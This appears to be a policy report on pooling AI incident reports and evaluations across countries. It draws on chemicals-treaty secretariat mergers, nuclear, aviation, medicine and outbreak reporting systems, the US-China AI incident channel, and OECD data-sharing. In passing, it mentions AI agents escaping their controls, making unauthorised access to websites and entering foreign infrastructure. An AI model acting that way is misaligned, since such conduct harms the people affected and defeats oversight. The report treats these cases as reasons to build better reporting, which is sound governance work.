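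When treaties share a secretariat, their parties can keep formal authority over it more easily than they can supervise it closely. In 2011 the conferences told Willis to prepare a reorganisation and carry it out. Only five governments and the EU commented on his plan, and the conferences did not review the result until spring 2013, more than a year after it had taken effect. He also published quarterly reports on spending, travel and contracts and invited questions, but no government had sent any by mid-November 2012. The parties could have overruled him at any conference, but few seem to have looked closely enough to know whether they should.

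### What the reviews found

Willis's office estimated that the merger would save $2.28 million to $2.55 million over 2012 and 2013. More than half of this, $1.20 million to $1.47 million, would come from holding the 2013 conferences together. The other $1.08 million or so came from measures such as cutting two director-level posts, giving up a floor of offices, freezing recruitment, travelling less and leasing fewer photocopiers. For comparison, the treaties' joint work plan was due to cost about $12.1 million over the same two years.

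Risby and Amador could not confirm the savings because the secretariat did not tell them how much the old arrangement had cost. Mexico had already asked for a comparison of the old and new costs. The EU pointed out that the plan created four senior posts for the new branch heads. Some interviewees argued that the conferences could have met free of charge at the FAO in Rome. The reviewers concluded that the merger's cost-effectiveness was "yet to be demonstrated".

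The Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm (BRS) secretariats merged mostly by sharing and rearranging existing posts, and large staff cuts played little part, according to *Lessons Learned from the BRS Conventions Synergies Process* (Boljkovac, Schally and Dodds, 2026). The single head holds a higher rank than the three heads had at the time of the merger, so part of the saving on salaries was spent on the new post.

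Many of the people Risby and Amador interviewed complained that the reorganisation had delayed services to governments. Staff were spending much of their time dismantling old systems and writing procedures. Among the developing and transition countries that answered the survey, 27% saw a slight reduction in administrative work and another 27% saw a clearer reduction. But each 27% can represent only a handful of countries, because BRS Conventions' *2013 Review of arrangements* lists only 18 governments that completed the survey online and two that replied in another form. The reviewers found no substantive evidence that the merger had reduced people's exposure to dangerous chemicals, though most of those they asked thought it was too early to tell.

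A second review followed in 2016. BRS Conventions' *2017 Review of arrangements* records that the consultancy Moore Stephens interviewed 100 people, received about 150 survey responses and made 40 recommendations. According to Boljkovac and colleagues, the review found clear organisational benefits that were mainly incremental and managerial. It could have been more independent, because its terms of reference, on InforMEA, had the secretariat hire the assessor, and the treaties' executive secretaries sat on the steering committee alongside the presidents of the three conferences.

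Insiders wrote the most favourable accounts. Michael Stanley-Jones, the first employee to serve all three treaties equally, argues in IPS's *How Clustering Multilateral Environmental Agreements Can Bring Multiple Benefits to the Environment* (2025) that replacing three executives with one made the work more coherent and saved money. Boljkovac advises a regional centre that works for two of the treaties. They are probably right about convenience, since a small country can now send one delegation to one city for all three conferences, but neither provides the missing cost comparison.

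Willis merged the staff in ten months, but the project most like a pooled AI database made the least progress. This was a joint "clearing-house", a single entry point for information on chemicals and waste, which the secretariats had been planning since 2009. The parties endorsed a $360,000 plan for it in 2010, but two years later Risby and Amador found no working system. Stockholm's staff were ahead of the others, nobody had settled the structure or contents, and money was short. In 2017 the conferences welcomed some progress but were still asking the secretariat to start carrying out its strategy "in a gradual and cost-effective manner".

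### The office in Rome and the mercury treaty

The Rotterdam Convention covers pesticides and industrial chemicals, so two UN bodies run its secretariat. FAO staff in Rome handle pesticides, and UNEP staff in Geneva handle the rest. The parties' request for a reorganisation covered only the UNEP staff, and Willis did not substantively consult the Rome office when he drew up his first plan. Risby and Amador found that the two offices had no agreed way of working together under the new structure, and listed this among the threats to the merger. The merger extended only to employees under UNEP's authority, and the FAO office still had its own executive secretary in 2017.

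The parties to the Minamata Convention on Mercury, which governments adopted in 2013, kept a separate secretariat, even though UNEP runs it too, also in Geneva. Perrez had expected Minamata to join the others. When the three conferences discussed this in April 2017, Switzerland wanted them to signal that Minamata would be welcome, and the African Group wanted to prepare for a merger. China, Jamaica and the United States urged caution, because the decision belonged to Minamata's own conference, which had not yet met.

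Membership probably contributed to that choice. In 2017 the United States belonged to Minamata but not to the other three treaties, so in a joint secretariat it would have helped to fund and direct staff whose other work it had no vote on. That gave it good reason to prefer a smaller office for Minamata alone.

The Minamata Convention has its own secretariat and buys services from the joint secretariat of the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions. The two secretariats charge each other only what the work costs (Minamata Convention, 2025). Minamata's staff helped with documents and registration for the other three treaties' conferences in spring 2025. For Minamata's own conference that November, its secretariat asked the joint secretariat for computing, document control, registration and travel arrangements for sponsored delegates. The two offices also share a calendar and run joint training,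 and they plan to continue in 2026 and 2027. Each conference keeps its own staff and budget, and either side can buy less without renegotiating a treaty.

Sharing a secretariat does not resolve overlaps between treaties' rules. In spring 2025 the Rotterdam Convention's conference considered a scientific committee's recommendation to add mercury to the chemicals the treaty controls. Some governments objected that this might duplicate the Minamata Convention and create more reporting, and the conference postponed the decision.

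### One committee for human rights

In 2006 Louise Arbour, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, proposed a much deeper merger. Seven human rights treaties each had a committee of independent experts, mostly part-time and unpaid, which examined governments' reports and commented on how well they were complying with the treaty. A country that had joined all seven owed seven series of reports, which often repeated the same background information. Arbour wanted to replace the committees with one permanent, full-time body that would look at a country's whole record together.

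Most of the treaties set up their committees in their own text, so governments would have had to amend the treaties or negotiate a new agreement to change the committees. Governments might have used the opportunity to weaken their obligations, and the old and new systems could have run side by side for years while countries ratified the change.

Many people who wanted stronger human rights protection also opposed the idea. Several committees and campaign groups feared that a general body would pay less attention to the people particular treaties were written to protect, such as women, children, migrant workers and victims of racial discrimination. Some governments had little interest in a more powerful supervisor. The plan found little support when officials and experts discussed it in Liechtenstein in July 2006, and Arbour's office did not get it adopted.

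Arbour's office already provided the staff for six of the seven committees. A separate UN division in New York staffed the seventh, on discrimination against women, until her office took over that work in 2008. Governments and committees accepted a shared secretariat in the same years that they rejected a shared body to judge compliance.

The effort to simplify reporting also survived. In 2006 the committees agreed on guidelines that let a government send them all one "common core document" with facts relevant to every treaty, such as the country's population, constitution, courts and general protection of rights. The government then adds a shorter report for each treaty. In 2007 the Committee against Torture began offering governments a list of questions in advance and treating their answers as the report, and other committees later did the same.

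The UN General Assembly encouraged both practices in 2014 and limited the core document to 42,400 words and each later report on a particular treaty to 21,200. A government may therefore still have to write up to 21,200 words for each treaty, even when its core document needs only updating. The system closely resembles a common form with local additions, and each committee still reaches its own conclusions. It depends on governments keeping the core document current, since an outdated one misinforms every committee.

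### Grouping the biodiversity treaties

Budget cuts have revived interest in merging secretariats. In 2025 the UN launched a reform programme called UN80, and Stanley-Jones suggested that treaties on biodiversity and climate might be ready to follow the chemicals example. Boljkovac and colleagues made a detailed proposal in March 2026 for the three biodiversity treaties that UNEP runs:

- the Convention on Biological Diversity, based in Montreal
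- CITES, which controls trade in endangered species, in Geneva
- the Convention on Migratory Species, in Bonn

Under their timetable, a political push at the UN in 2026 would lead to a discussion at the UN Environment Assembly in December 2027 and then to the treaties' conferences in 2028 and 2029. They think governments could finish by 2030, but only if each treaty's governing body decides to take part, because no governing body can bind another and the three treaties have different members.

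They expect more resistance than the chemicals merger met. CITES works through permits and border checks and can recommend suspending a country's trade, whereas the Convention on Biological Diversity mostly relies on national plans and reports. Trade and enforcement officials are prominent in CITES, and environment ministries in the biodiversity convention. Governments may also fear that a pooled budget would make them pay for another treaty's priorities. Such plans can also fail late. Members of the wetlands convention, which a conservation body outside the UN hosts, all supported a move to UNEP at first, but after ten years of work they did not approve it.

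Boljkovac and colleagues therefore recommend something closer to Minamata's arrangement than to a full merger. The treaties would share tools, training, a help desk and a roster of experts, and align the indicators and deadlines for national reports. They would not hold joint conferences or pool their budgets. These proposals come from three individuals, and only each treaty's member governments can adopt them.

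### Which conditions AI meets

Several conditions helped the chemicals merger, and the cases that stopped short of a merger show which of them mattered.

| Condition | Chemicals treaties | AI reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Members with the legal power to decide | Three conferences of the parties | No global treaty on incident or evaluation reports |
| One employer | UNEP, except in Rome | None |
| Offices in one place | Geneva, except the FAO's | Authorities and institutes in many capitals |
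| Similar membership | Between 160 and 186 countries in each | Rival groups with few members in common |
| Closely related subjects | Chemicals from production to waste | The same models, and sometimes the same incident |
| A government willing to pay and persist | Switzerland | China, for an organisation with no Western members |
| A trial period and a review | Two years, then reviews in 2013 and 2017 | Governments could copy this |

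AI clearly meets only the condition on related subjects, though in one respect it meets that condition better than chemicals did. A single incident involving one model can concern authorities in California, Brussels and Canberra at the same time, whereas the Basel and Stockholm conventions often deal with the same substance at different stages of its life.

The largest gap is the lack of treaties on AI incident reporting. The closest treaty is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which requires governments to report on their own measures but does not require developers to report incidents. National laws on AI reporting have no conference of the parties that could appoint a joint head or approve a joint budget. Each legislature would have to authorise its own regulator to take part, which is harder than passing three matching decisions at one meeting, as the Basel, Rotterdam and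 Stockholm conventions did in Bali. The OECD could fill some of the gap by employing the shared staff, but China and India are not members.

Distance seems to matter less than shared membership and a shared employer. Boljkovac and colleagues regard office location as secondary now that staff can work together online, and the secretariat of the Minamata Convention on mercury stayed separate even though it was in the same city as the others. The FAO's office stayed outside because its staff had a different employer, and Minamata's probably did because the treaty had different members.

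Governments could learn from the chemicals merger how to share staff, but not whether they would keep control over companies' files. The chemicals reports come from governments about themselves, and the secretariat does not decide whether they have broken the rules. An AI custodian would hold companies' confidential accounts of their own failures, which a regulator might need quickly to impose a penalty.

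Buying services requires the fewest of these conditions. Australia's planned regulator could pay another body for translation, a reporting platform or staff to answer calls at night, while the law still required developers to report to the Australian government. Governments could also agree on a core set of facts, as the human rights committees did, without giving any other authority a say in their decisions. Neither step requires a treaty, and a government that disliked the result could withdraw.

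## Do governments and companies report fully to a shared database?

Governments that pool AI reports will still depend on someone to file them. Nuclear power, aviation, medicine and infectious disease control have had international reporting systems for decades, and none gets a complete record. How much goes unreported depends largely on who files the reports and what consequences they can face afterwards. The table has two rows for aviation because the European and American systems work very differently.

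| System | Who files | Who holds the reports | Who may read them | How much is missing | Use in punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Governments, by choice | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) | Regulators, operators and experts in member countries | Unknown; governments send a small selection | None |
| Aviation in the EU | Staff and firms, by law, through national authorities | A central EU repository | Aviation authorities and accident investigators; some others on request | Unknown | Authorities may not use reports to assign blame |
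| Aviation in the US | Staff, by choice | NASA | Everyone, with names removed | Unknown | Filing usually spares the reporter a penalty |
| Medicines | Doctors, patients and companies, through national centres | Uppsala Monitoring Centre, for the World Health Organization (WHO) | National centres; the public sees totals | Probably most side effects | None by the centre; regulators can punish companies that fail to report |
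| Disease outbreaks | Governments, under a treaty | WHO | Other governments; the public sees WHO's notices | Unknown; WHO often hears first from unofficial sources | No formal penalty |

### Nuclear power

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, but they found the leak after about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there had not heard about Davis-Besse. They made the same mistake for much longer, and about half the reactor core melted.

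The NEA set up an international reporting system soon afterwards, and the IAEA extended it to its own members in 1983. The two agencies now run it jointly. Reactor operators report to their national regulator, as national law requires, rather than to the system itself. A national coordinator then picks the events that hold lessons for other countries and writes up the causes and remedies. The agencies publish a general summary every few years, but only people in the participating countries' nuclear sectors can read the reports.

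The database is small because the coordinators choose which events to report. Each year it receives about 80 reports from more than 400 reactors, while France's regulator alone receives reports of several hundred significant safety events. Most of the events left out are probably minor, but outsiders can't tell whether a government has also left out an embarrassing one, because the agencies do not see the national files.

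After Chernobyl, nuclear operators also formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members report events to one another in confidence and inspect each other's plants. Regulators generally do not see these reports. AI developers might likewise be more open with each other than with a government, though they compete for the same customers, which nuclear operators rarely do.

### Aviation

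On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the reports. NASA's staff read each one, call the reporter if they need more detail, and remove anything that identifies the people involved before sharing the lessons with the FAA. The FAA also promises not to fine or suspend someone who reported within ten days, provided the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and the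 person has no recent record of violations.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which compares reporting systems in nine American industries. The paper calls the system the gold standard for voluntary reporting, but it has proved hard to copy. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar programme, also with NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, and some of those later left because they thought it ineffective.

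Nobody knows what share of pilots' mistakes are reported to NASA, because nobody knows how many mistakes pilots make. The share is easier to estimate for collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of those involving commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. A bird strike often leaves a mark, and a pilot, a mechanic and an air traffic controller may each notice it, but an AI agent's misbehaviour in an internal test may leave traces only in the developer's own logs.

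Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 requires pilots, engineers, controllers and other aviation staff to report listed kinds of event to their employer within 72 hours. The employer then has 72 hours to tell the national authority, which enters the report in a national database and must send it to the European Central Repository within 30 days. Aviation authorities and accident investigators across the EU can read the whole repository online. This resembles what supporters of national reporting want, since each country receives its own reports first, but every authority can also see the other countries' reports.

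The regulation forbids authorities to use the reports to assign blame or liability. Staff lose their protection if they acted wilfully or showed a severe disregard for an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies. To encourage candour, the regulation also keeps the reports secret from the public. After a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, the Dutch broadcaster RTL asked its government for reports on safety in Ukrainian airspace. The EU's Court of Justice held in January 2024 that neither the public nor the media had a right to see them. A similar rule for AI would have kept the Australian parliament from obtaining its file on the Medicare breach.

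### Medicines

VigiBase, WHO's database of suspected side effects, holds more than 40 million reports from over 150 countries. Doctors, patients and drug companies report to national centres, which forward the reports to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, a foundation in Sweden. The national centres can search the full database, and the public can look up totals for each medicine.

Most drug side effects never reach VigiBase, the World Health Organization's shared database of reports. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared reports with cases found by other means. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. The median was 85% among studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs. These studies tested national reporting systems, but VigiBase can hold only what those systems collect.

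A database with such large gaps can still reveal danger, because the Uppsala centre does not need to know how often a reaction happens. It compares the number of reports linking a drug to a reaction with the number it would expect if the two were unrelated:

*expected reports = (reports on the drug × reports of the reaction) ÷ all reports*

Suppose a database has a million reports, of which 2,000 concern one drug and 5,000 mention liver failure. Chance alone would produce about 10 reports of liver failure with that drug. If there are 40, the centre has reason to investigate. The centre measures the gap as log₂[(observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5)], which is about 1.9 here. Adding 0.5 to both numbers stops one or two stray reports of a rare combination from looking alarming.

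Under-reporting has little effect on this comparison if it affects all drugs about equally, but a rush of reports about one drug after news coverage distorts the result. The same method could be applied to an AI database to check whether reports on one model mention deception more often than reports on others. The distortion could be severe, though, because the few leading developers attract very different amounts of attention and their own laboratories would supply many of the reports.

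Companies also under-report, despite legal duties. In 2012 British inspectors found that Roche had collected about 80,000 reports through a support scheme for American patients without properly assessing them for side effects. The reports included 15,161 deaths, though many of the patients were already seriously ill. EU regulators later concluded that the lapse did not change the medicines' balance of benefits and risks. VigiBase's managers could not have found the missing reports because, unlike the British regulator, they had no power to inspect Roche.

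### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, require governments to notify WHO of events that may become international emergencies. Officials have 48 hours to assess an event. They must then notify WHO within 24 hours if the answer to at least two of these four questions is yes:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
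- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Governments must report every case of a few diseases, such as smallpox. The test suits uncertain situations because it requires a government to report before anyone has proved the cause or counted the victims. The EU's rule for high-risk AI applies only after harm has occurred.

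Governments wrote the current regulations after an outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease. The first cases appeared in southern China in November 2002, but the government did not report the outbreak to WHO until February 2003. The delay broke no rule because the older regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

The hardest test of the new rules was the outbreak in Wuhan. On 31 December 2019 WHO's office in China found a statement about a cluster of pneumonia cases on the website of the city's health commission. WHO asked the government for information on 1 January, and on 3 January officials reported 44 cases. That delay was short, and it is debatable whether it broke the deadlines. The later delays are harder to defend, because the regulations also require governments to keep sending detailed information, including laboratory results. A Chinese state laboratory had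 sequenced the virus by 2 January, but other countries had to wait for a sequence until 11 January, when a team led by the Shanghai virologist Zhang Yongzhen published one without official approval. The government shared its own a day later. Officials did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January.

WHO learned of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan as early as it did because the International Health Regulations allow it to use unofficial reports and then ask the government to confirm them. It has said that more than 60% of first reports of outbreaks come from unofficial sources, including the press. Without the same right, the custodian of a shared AI database would know only what governments and companies chose to send.

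WHO cannot fine a government for reporting an outbreak late, but other countries can impose restrictions that hurt a government that reports promptly. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. A government that quickly reported an AI incident could be hurt in a similar way if other countries blocked its companies' models while governments that reported more slowly escaped attention.

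### Why learning and punishment pull apart

Wei and Heim looked for lessons on designing reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. Reporting can serve safety learning, where others use a report to avoid repeating the failure, and accountability, where an authority uses it to make someone correct a fault or pay a penalty. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both aims, because each calls for a different design.

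| | For learning | For accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Near misses and small faults as well as harm | Mostly deaths and other serious harm |
| Reporting | Usually voluntary | Usually compulsory |
| Reporter's name | Hidden or removed | Known, so that officials can investigate |
| Who receives reports | Often a body without power to punish | A regulator |

The conflict is easy to see from the point of view of a company deciding whether to report something nobody else has noticed. If it reports, it pays whatever penalty the event carries. If it stays silent, it pays a larger penalty, but only if someone finds out. Fear of punishment will make it report only when:

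*penalty after reporting < chance of discovery × penalty for hiding*

To deter an organization from hiding an event that has a 90% chance of being discovered, the penalty for hiding it needs to be only slightly larger than the penalty for reporting it. If the chance is 2%, the penalty for hiding must be more than 50 times larger. Threats therefore work well for events that are likely to be discovered, such as a death in a hospital, but badly for events that are easy to hide, such as a near miss in a laboratory. If reporting carries no penalty, even a small chance of discovery is enough. This calculation leaves out embarrassment, lawsuits and the risk of helping competitors, which all discourage reporting even when the regulator has promised leniency.

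Near misses provide most of the information about incidents. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused no harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

Compulsory reporting has probably achieved more than voluntary reporting would have. Manufacturers file about 90% of the reports in the main US database of problems with medical products, because the law requires them to. American states that made companies report data breaches to the state attorney general had 10.1% fewer consumer complaints of identity theft on average, perhaps because firms took more care with data. But companies exploit loopholes. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and firms there did not report thefts even when the attackers had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches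 fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

Regulators have another conflict of interest. Some avoid asking for reports that might make their own supervision look poor. A body that only collects and analyses reports has less reason to avoid them, which helps explain why NASA works well as the collector of aviation safety reports. However, such a body can't force anyone to make changes.

Countries could run two reporting systems side by side, as American aviation does with compulsory accident reports and NASA's voluntary scheme. Serious incidents would go to national authorities under national law, and near misses would go to a shared body without enforcement powers. Developers would need clear rules on which events to report to which body. Otherwise a company could send an awkward incident only to the shared body and claim that it had reported it.

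Wei and Heim doubt that the NASA model would transfer to AI. Developers compete hard and have been reluctant to disclose even basic facts about their models. Labour unions help to run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions. Anonymity, NASA's main protection, would also be weaker. Only a few companies could report a loss of control over one of the strongest models, so readers could probably guess which one it was, though an individual employee's identity would be easier to hide.

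The study offers guidance on design and did not measure which kind of system prevents more harm. It also covers only American industries, where a single Congress can create both a regulator and a separate body to receive reports.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The two governments would use it to notify each other, much as countries do under the rules on disease outbreaks, but without an intermediary like the WHO.

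In California in 2023, the United States and China discussed an emergency line for AI, and the following year they sent delegations to Switzerland. There the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to US restrictions on chip exports, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The idea of an emergency line returned in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems.

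The United States and China held their first formal AI dialogue in September, during trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington, and both governments announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Their descriptions of it were nearly identical, but the White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", where Beijing wrote "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

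Trump limited the idea the same weekend. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel*, and he put the American lead at a year or more. He was talking about technology in general, so the remark doesn't necessarily rule out incident reports. But a useful report on an escaped agent would have to describe what the agent could do and how it got past its controls, which is the kind of information he did not want to share. He may be more willing to approve a bare warning that an incident has happened.

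Even a bare warning could matter in an emergency. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, imagines agents from one country getting into sensitive infrastructure in the other. Without a way to talk, the first country's government might struggle to convince the other that it was not attacking. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, lists unsettled questions, including whether the agreement defines an incident and who would handle communications on each side.

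Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, raised similar questions, writing that the governments had to settle which incidents to notify, how fast, what to share and what happens if one side keeps quiet (text in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). The outbreak regulations specify the first three but have no real answer for a government that keeps quiet.

The larger problem is that neither the US nor the Chinese government can pass on incidents its own companies have not reported to it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a threshold for notifying each other. He thought an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would probably trigger a notification. The Medicare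 breach would have met that threshold if it had happened in China, but Washington would have known about it only if OpenAI had volunteered the information.

Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin make this argument most fully in a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. They start by noting that the United States has no federal reporting duty. A White House agreement with the industry commits companies to find and fix safety problems, but sets no deadlines and does not require them to tell a regulator. A presidential task force is working on reporting mechanisms but lacks a regulator's powers. The federal centre that tests AI models has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

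China has more power over its companies than the US does, but it has spread the work across several ministries and agencies. Many of its leading technical experts work in research institutes that cannot demand a company's models or internal logs. Lee and Hedlin want both governments to fix such weaknesses before relying on the channel. In the meantime, the US could use the reports that companies must file with California, if the state and federal governments agreed to share them. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could move first on cooperation with China while Washington took longer.

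There has been little follow-up. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen during the summit of 18 and 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out, and Trump used the trip to oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

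The second dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Three days earlier, Gilad Abiri wrote in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the two sides should discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. By early December, neither government appeared to have published an account of the meeting, a definition of an incident or the names of the offices that would answer a call. The channel might work in private, but for now it is best understood as an agreement to create one.

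### Counting one incident several times

Incomplete databases can also overcount. The website ai-incidents.eu opened with 25,824 records from seven international collections, according to the Austrian newspaper Heute. The collections include the OECD's incident monitor, the AI Incident Database, MITRE ATLAS (a catalogue of attacks on AI systems), and collections on misbehaving models and on invented citations in court cases. City Update, a Düsseldorf company that sells AI services, runs the site.

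The total counts records rather than incidents, and several records can describe one event. The Medicare breach could easily enter the OECD's monitor through a news article, the AI Incident Database through a volunteer, and the collection on misbehaving models through a researcher. A merged register would then contain three records of the same breach.

The register's 25,824 records may describe far fewer events, because the same event can appear in several of its seven collections. Assuming no collection lists an event twice, there would be 25,824 events if the collections didn't overlap and about 3,700 if every event appeared in all seven. Neither extreme is likely. In an invented example where half the events appear in one collection, a quarter in two and a quarter in three, each event has 1.75 records on average and the register describes about 14,800 events. Overlap is probably greatest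 between the two collections that rely on press reports, and small between the collections of court cases and of attacks on AI systems.

The Uppsala centre also receives duplicate reports about medicines, since a patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may all report one reaction. It uses software that compares pairs of reports on details such as the patient's age and sex, the country, the drugs, the reaction and the date. A match on a rare detail counts for more than a match on a common one. For example, two reports of the same unusual reaction to the same three drugs on the same day are probably one case. The software marks likely duplicates for checking.

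AI records contain less to compare, because the OECD's common form makes most identifying details optional. It would be simpler for the first authority that receives a report to assign a reference number, which the developer would quote in every later filing on the same event. This would work for official reports but not for press accounts or user complaints, because journalists and users would not know the number.

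Deleting duplicates would also waste information. In the FAA's records of wildlife strikes, air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added detail to another 7% that duplicated reports from elsewhere. A second account of an AI incident could be even more valuable if the first came from the developer and the second from the victim. Ai-incidents.eu labels each record as based on a provider's statement, an affected person's report or an independent investigation, which would help readers compare accounts of the same incident once they had linked the records.

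Even a correct count of harms would not show whether AI is becoming more dangerous. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) points out that reported harms can double because systems fail more often, people report more, detection improves or use has doubled. To tell these causes apart, officials need to know how many times harm could have happened. They generally lack this number, except for self-driving cars, where regulators can divide crashes by miles driven.

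In health care, Santoro finds at least three measures of use, each of which would give a different rate for the same harms. Officials could count every output of an AI system, every decision in which a clinician responded to one, or every patient visit in which AI played any part. Counting outputs is not very useful, since one hospital stay can generate hundreds that nobody reads. Visits are easier to count, but counting them treats a trivial use of AI the same as a decisive one. Decisions come closest to what matters, but most hospitals' records do not yet identify them.

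Developers hold most of the usage figures for general-purpose models. Authorities could use a common form to collect the number of users or agent runs while a fault existed, then compare incident rates across companies. Developers may regard those figures as commercial secrets.

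## Can countries share evaluations and still decide for themselves?

Governments have had more success sharing safety tests than collecting complete incident reports. Companies must submit evidence before they can sell a pesticide or a pacemaker, so regulators argue less about missing reports than about whose evidence to trust. Many settle this through reliance, which means using another authority's tests or findings while still making their own decisions.

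### One laboratory study for 45 countries

Testing a new pesticide ingredient costs its maker about €21.5 million, according to the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*. If regulators on three continents each insisted on their own tests, the company could pay that three times. In 1981 the OECD's council adopted a binding rule, Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD), which requires member countries to accept each other's safety studies if the studies meet two standards.

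One standard is the OECD's set of about 160 Test Guidelines, each describing how to run a particular kind of test. The other is Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), which has rules on how laboratories organise and record their work. Under GLP, a named director is responsible for each study, quality assurance staff check it, and the laboratory archives its raw data (for 15 years in Germany) so that an inspector can reconstruct what happened.

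All 38 OECD members take part, along with Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. Together they have 40% of the world's population (Schmidtsdorff and Strüh, 2026, *35 Years of GLP in Germany*). China is outside the system, so other countries don't have to accept studies from Chinese laboratories. German inspectors do monitor three of these laboratories to support Germany's own regulators.

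The OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system covers test data and leaves the conclusions to each country. *Experiences from the OECD with Hazard Assessment and Its Tools* (Carregal Romero, 2025) explains that assessments follow national law, though governments may choose to accept each other's. Governments often reach different decisions. The EU withdrew the weedkiller atrazine in 2004 because it could exceed the European limit for pesticides in groundwater, while the United States kept it on the market. A government that does its own assessment needs about two person-years of staff time to review the data on one pesticide.

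The OECD's latest estimate of the savings appears to be around €410 million a year, from its web page *Chemical safety and biosafety*. Another of its web pages, *Testing of chemicals*, still gives €309 million. That figure comes from the OECD's 2019 study *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*, which sets out the calculation.

| Source of saving or cost | Per year |
|---|---|
| Pesticide tests that companies need not repeat | €206.9 million |
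| Tests of biocides, such as disinfectants | €61.3 million |
| Tests of new industrial chemicals, including some that computer predictions replaced | €44.7 million |
| Tests of existing industrial chemicals | €0.8 million |
| Common formats for pesticide applications and government reviews | €4.2 million |
| Cost of the OECD programme | −€8.4 million |
| **Net saving** | **€309.5 million** |

Common formats account for only about 1% of the savings. Nearly all the rest comes from avoiding repeat tests, which fits the earlier finding that a common form would save an AI developer little money.

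The pesticide figure is easy to reconstruct. The OECD assumed that companies launch 11 new substances a year in an average of 3.5 world regions, and that without MAD each further region would refuse 35% of the data. The saving is then:

*11 substances × €21.5 million × 35% refused × 2.5 further regions = €206.9 million*

The 35% came from an industry survey, and the OECD considers it conservative. If regulators would refuse only 20%, the saving would fall to about €118 million. By the same formula, sharing AI evaluations would save little today, because few governments require such tests, so a developer has few other regions where it must repeat them.

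### Who checks the laboratories

The laboratory rules were a response to fraud. In the 1970s, American inspectors found that laboratories testing medicines had replaced dead animals without recording it and altered data to match their final reports. The United States made its rules binding in 1979, and the OECD based its own on an earlier draft of the American rules.

Each country now inspects its own laboratories. Germany has 17 inspection authorities for 143 facilities, which they visit about every three years. Inspectors from other countries evaluate each national programme every ten years. After one of these evaluations, Germany shortened its maximum interval between inspections from four years to three. A government can also ask another country about a particular laboratory's record, and companies can tell the OECD if a country rejects a study that it should have accepted.

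Inspections do not catch everything. By February 2020 German authorities were investigating the laboratory LPT over animal welfare, and media reports alleged that it had also manipulated study results. *Animal welfare provisions and good laboratory practice* (2020), from Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, states that the European file on the weedkiller glyphosate contained 24 LPT studies among more than 900 other studies and publications. None of the 24 tested long-term toxicity, and the institute saw no reason to change its assessment. The countries preparing the next European assessment said they would reject LPT's work if investigators proved fraud or raised serious doubts about its procedures, according to Ctgb's *AGG about fraud suspicion* (2020). Sharing data had exposed every country that used LPT's studies to the risk of problems at that laboratory, but good records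 let the institute identify the studies and judge how much depended on them.

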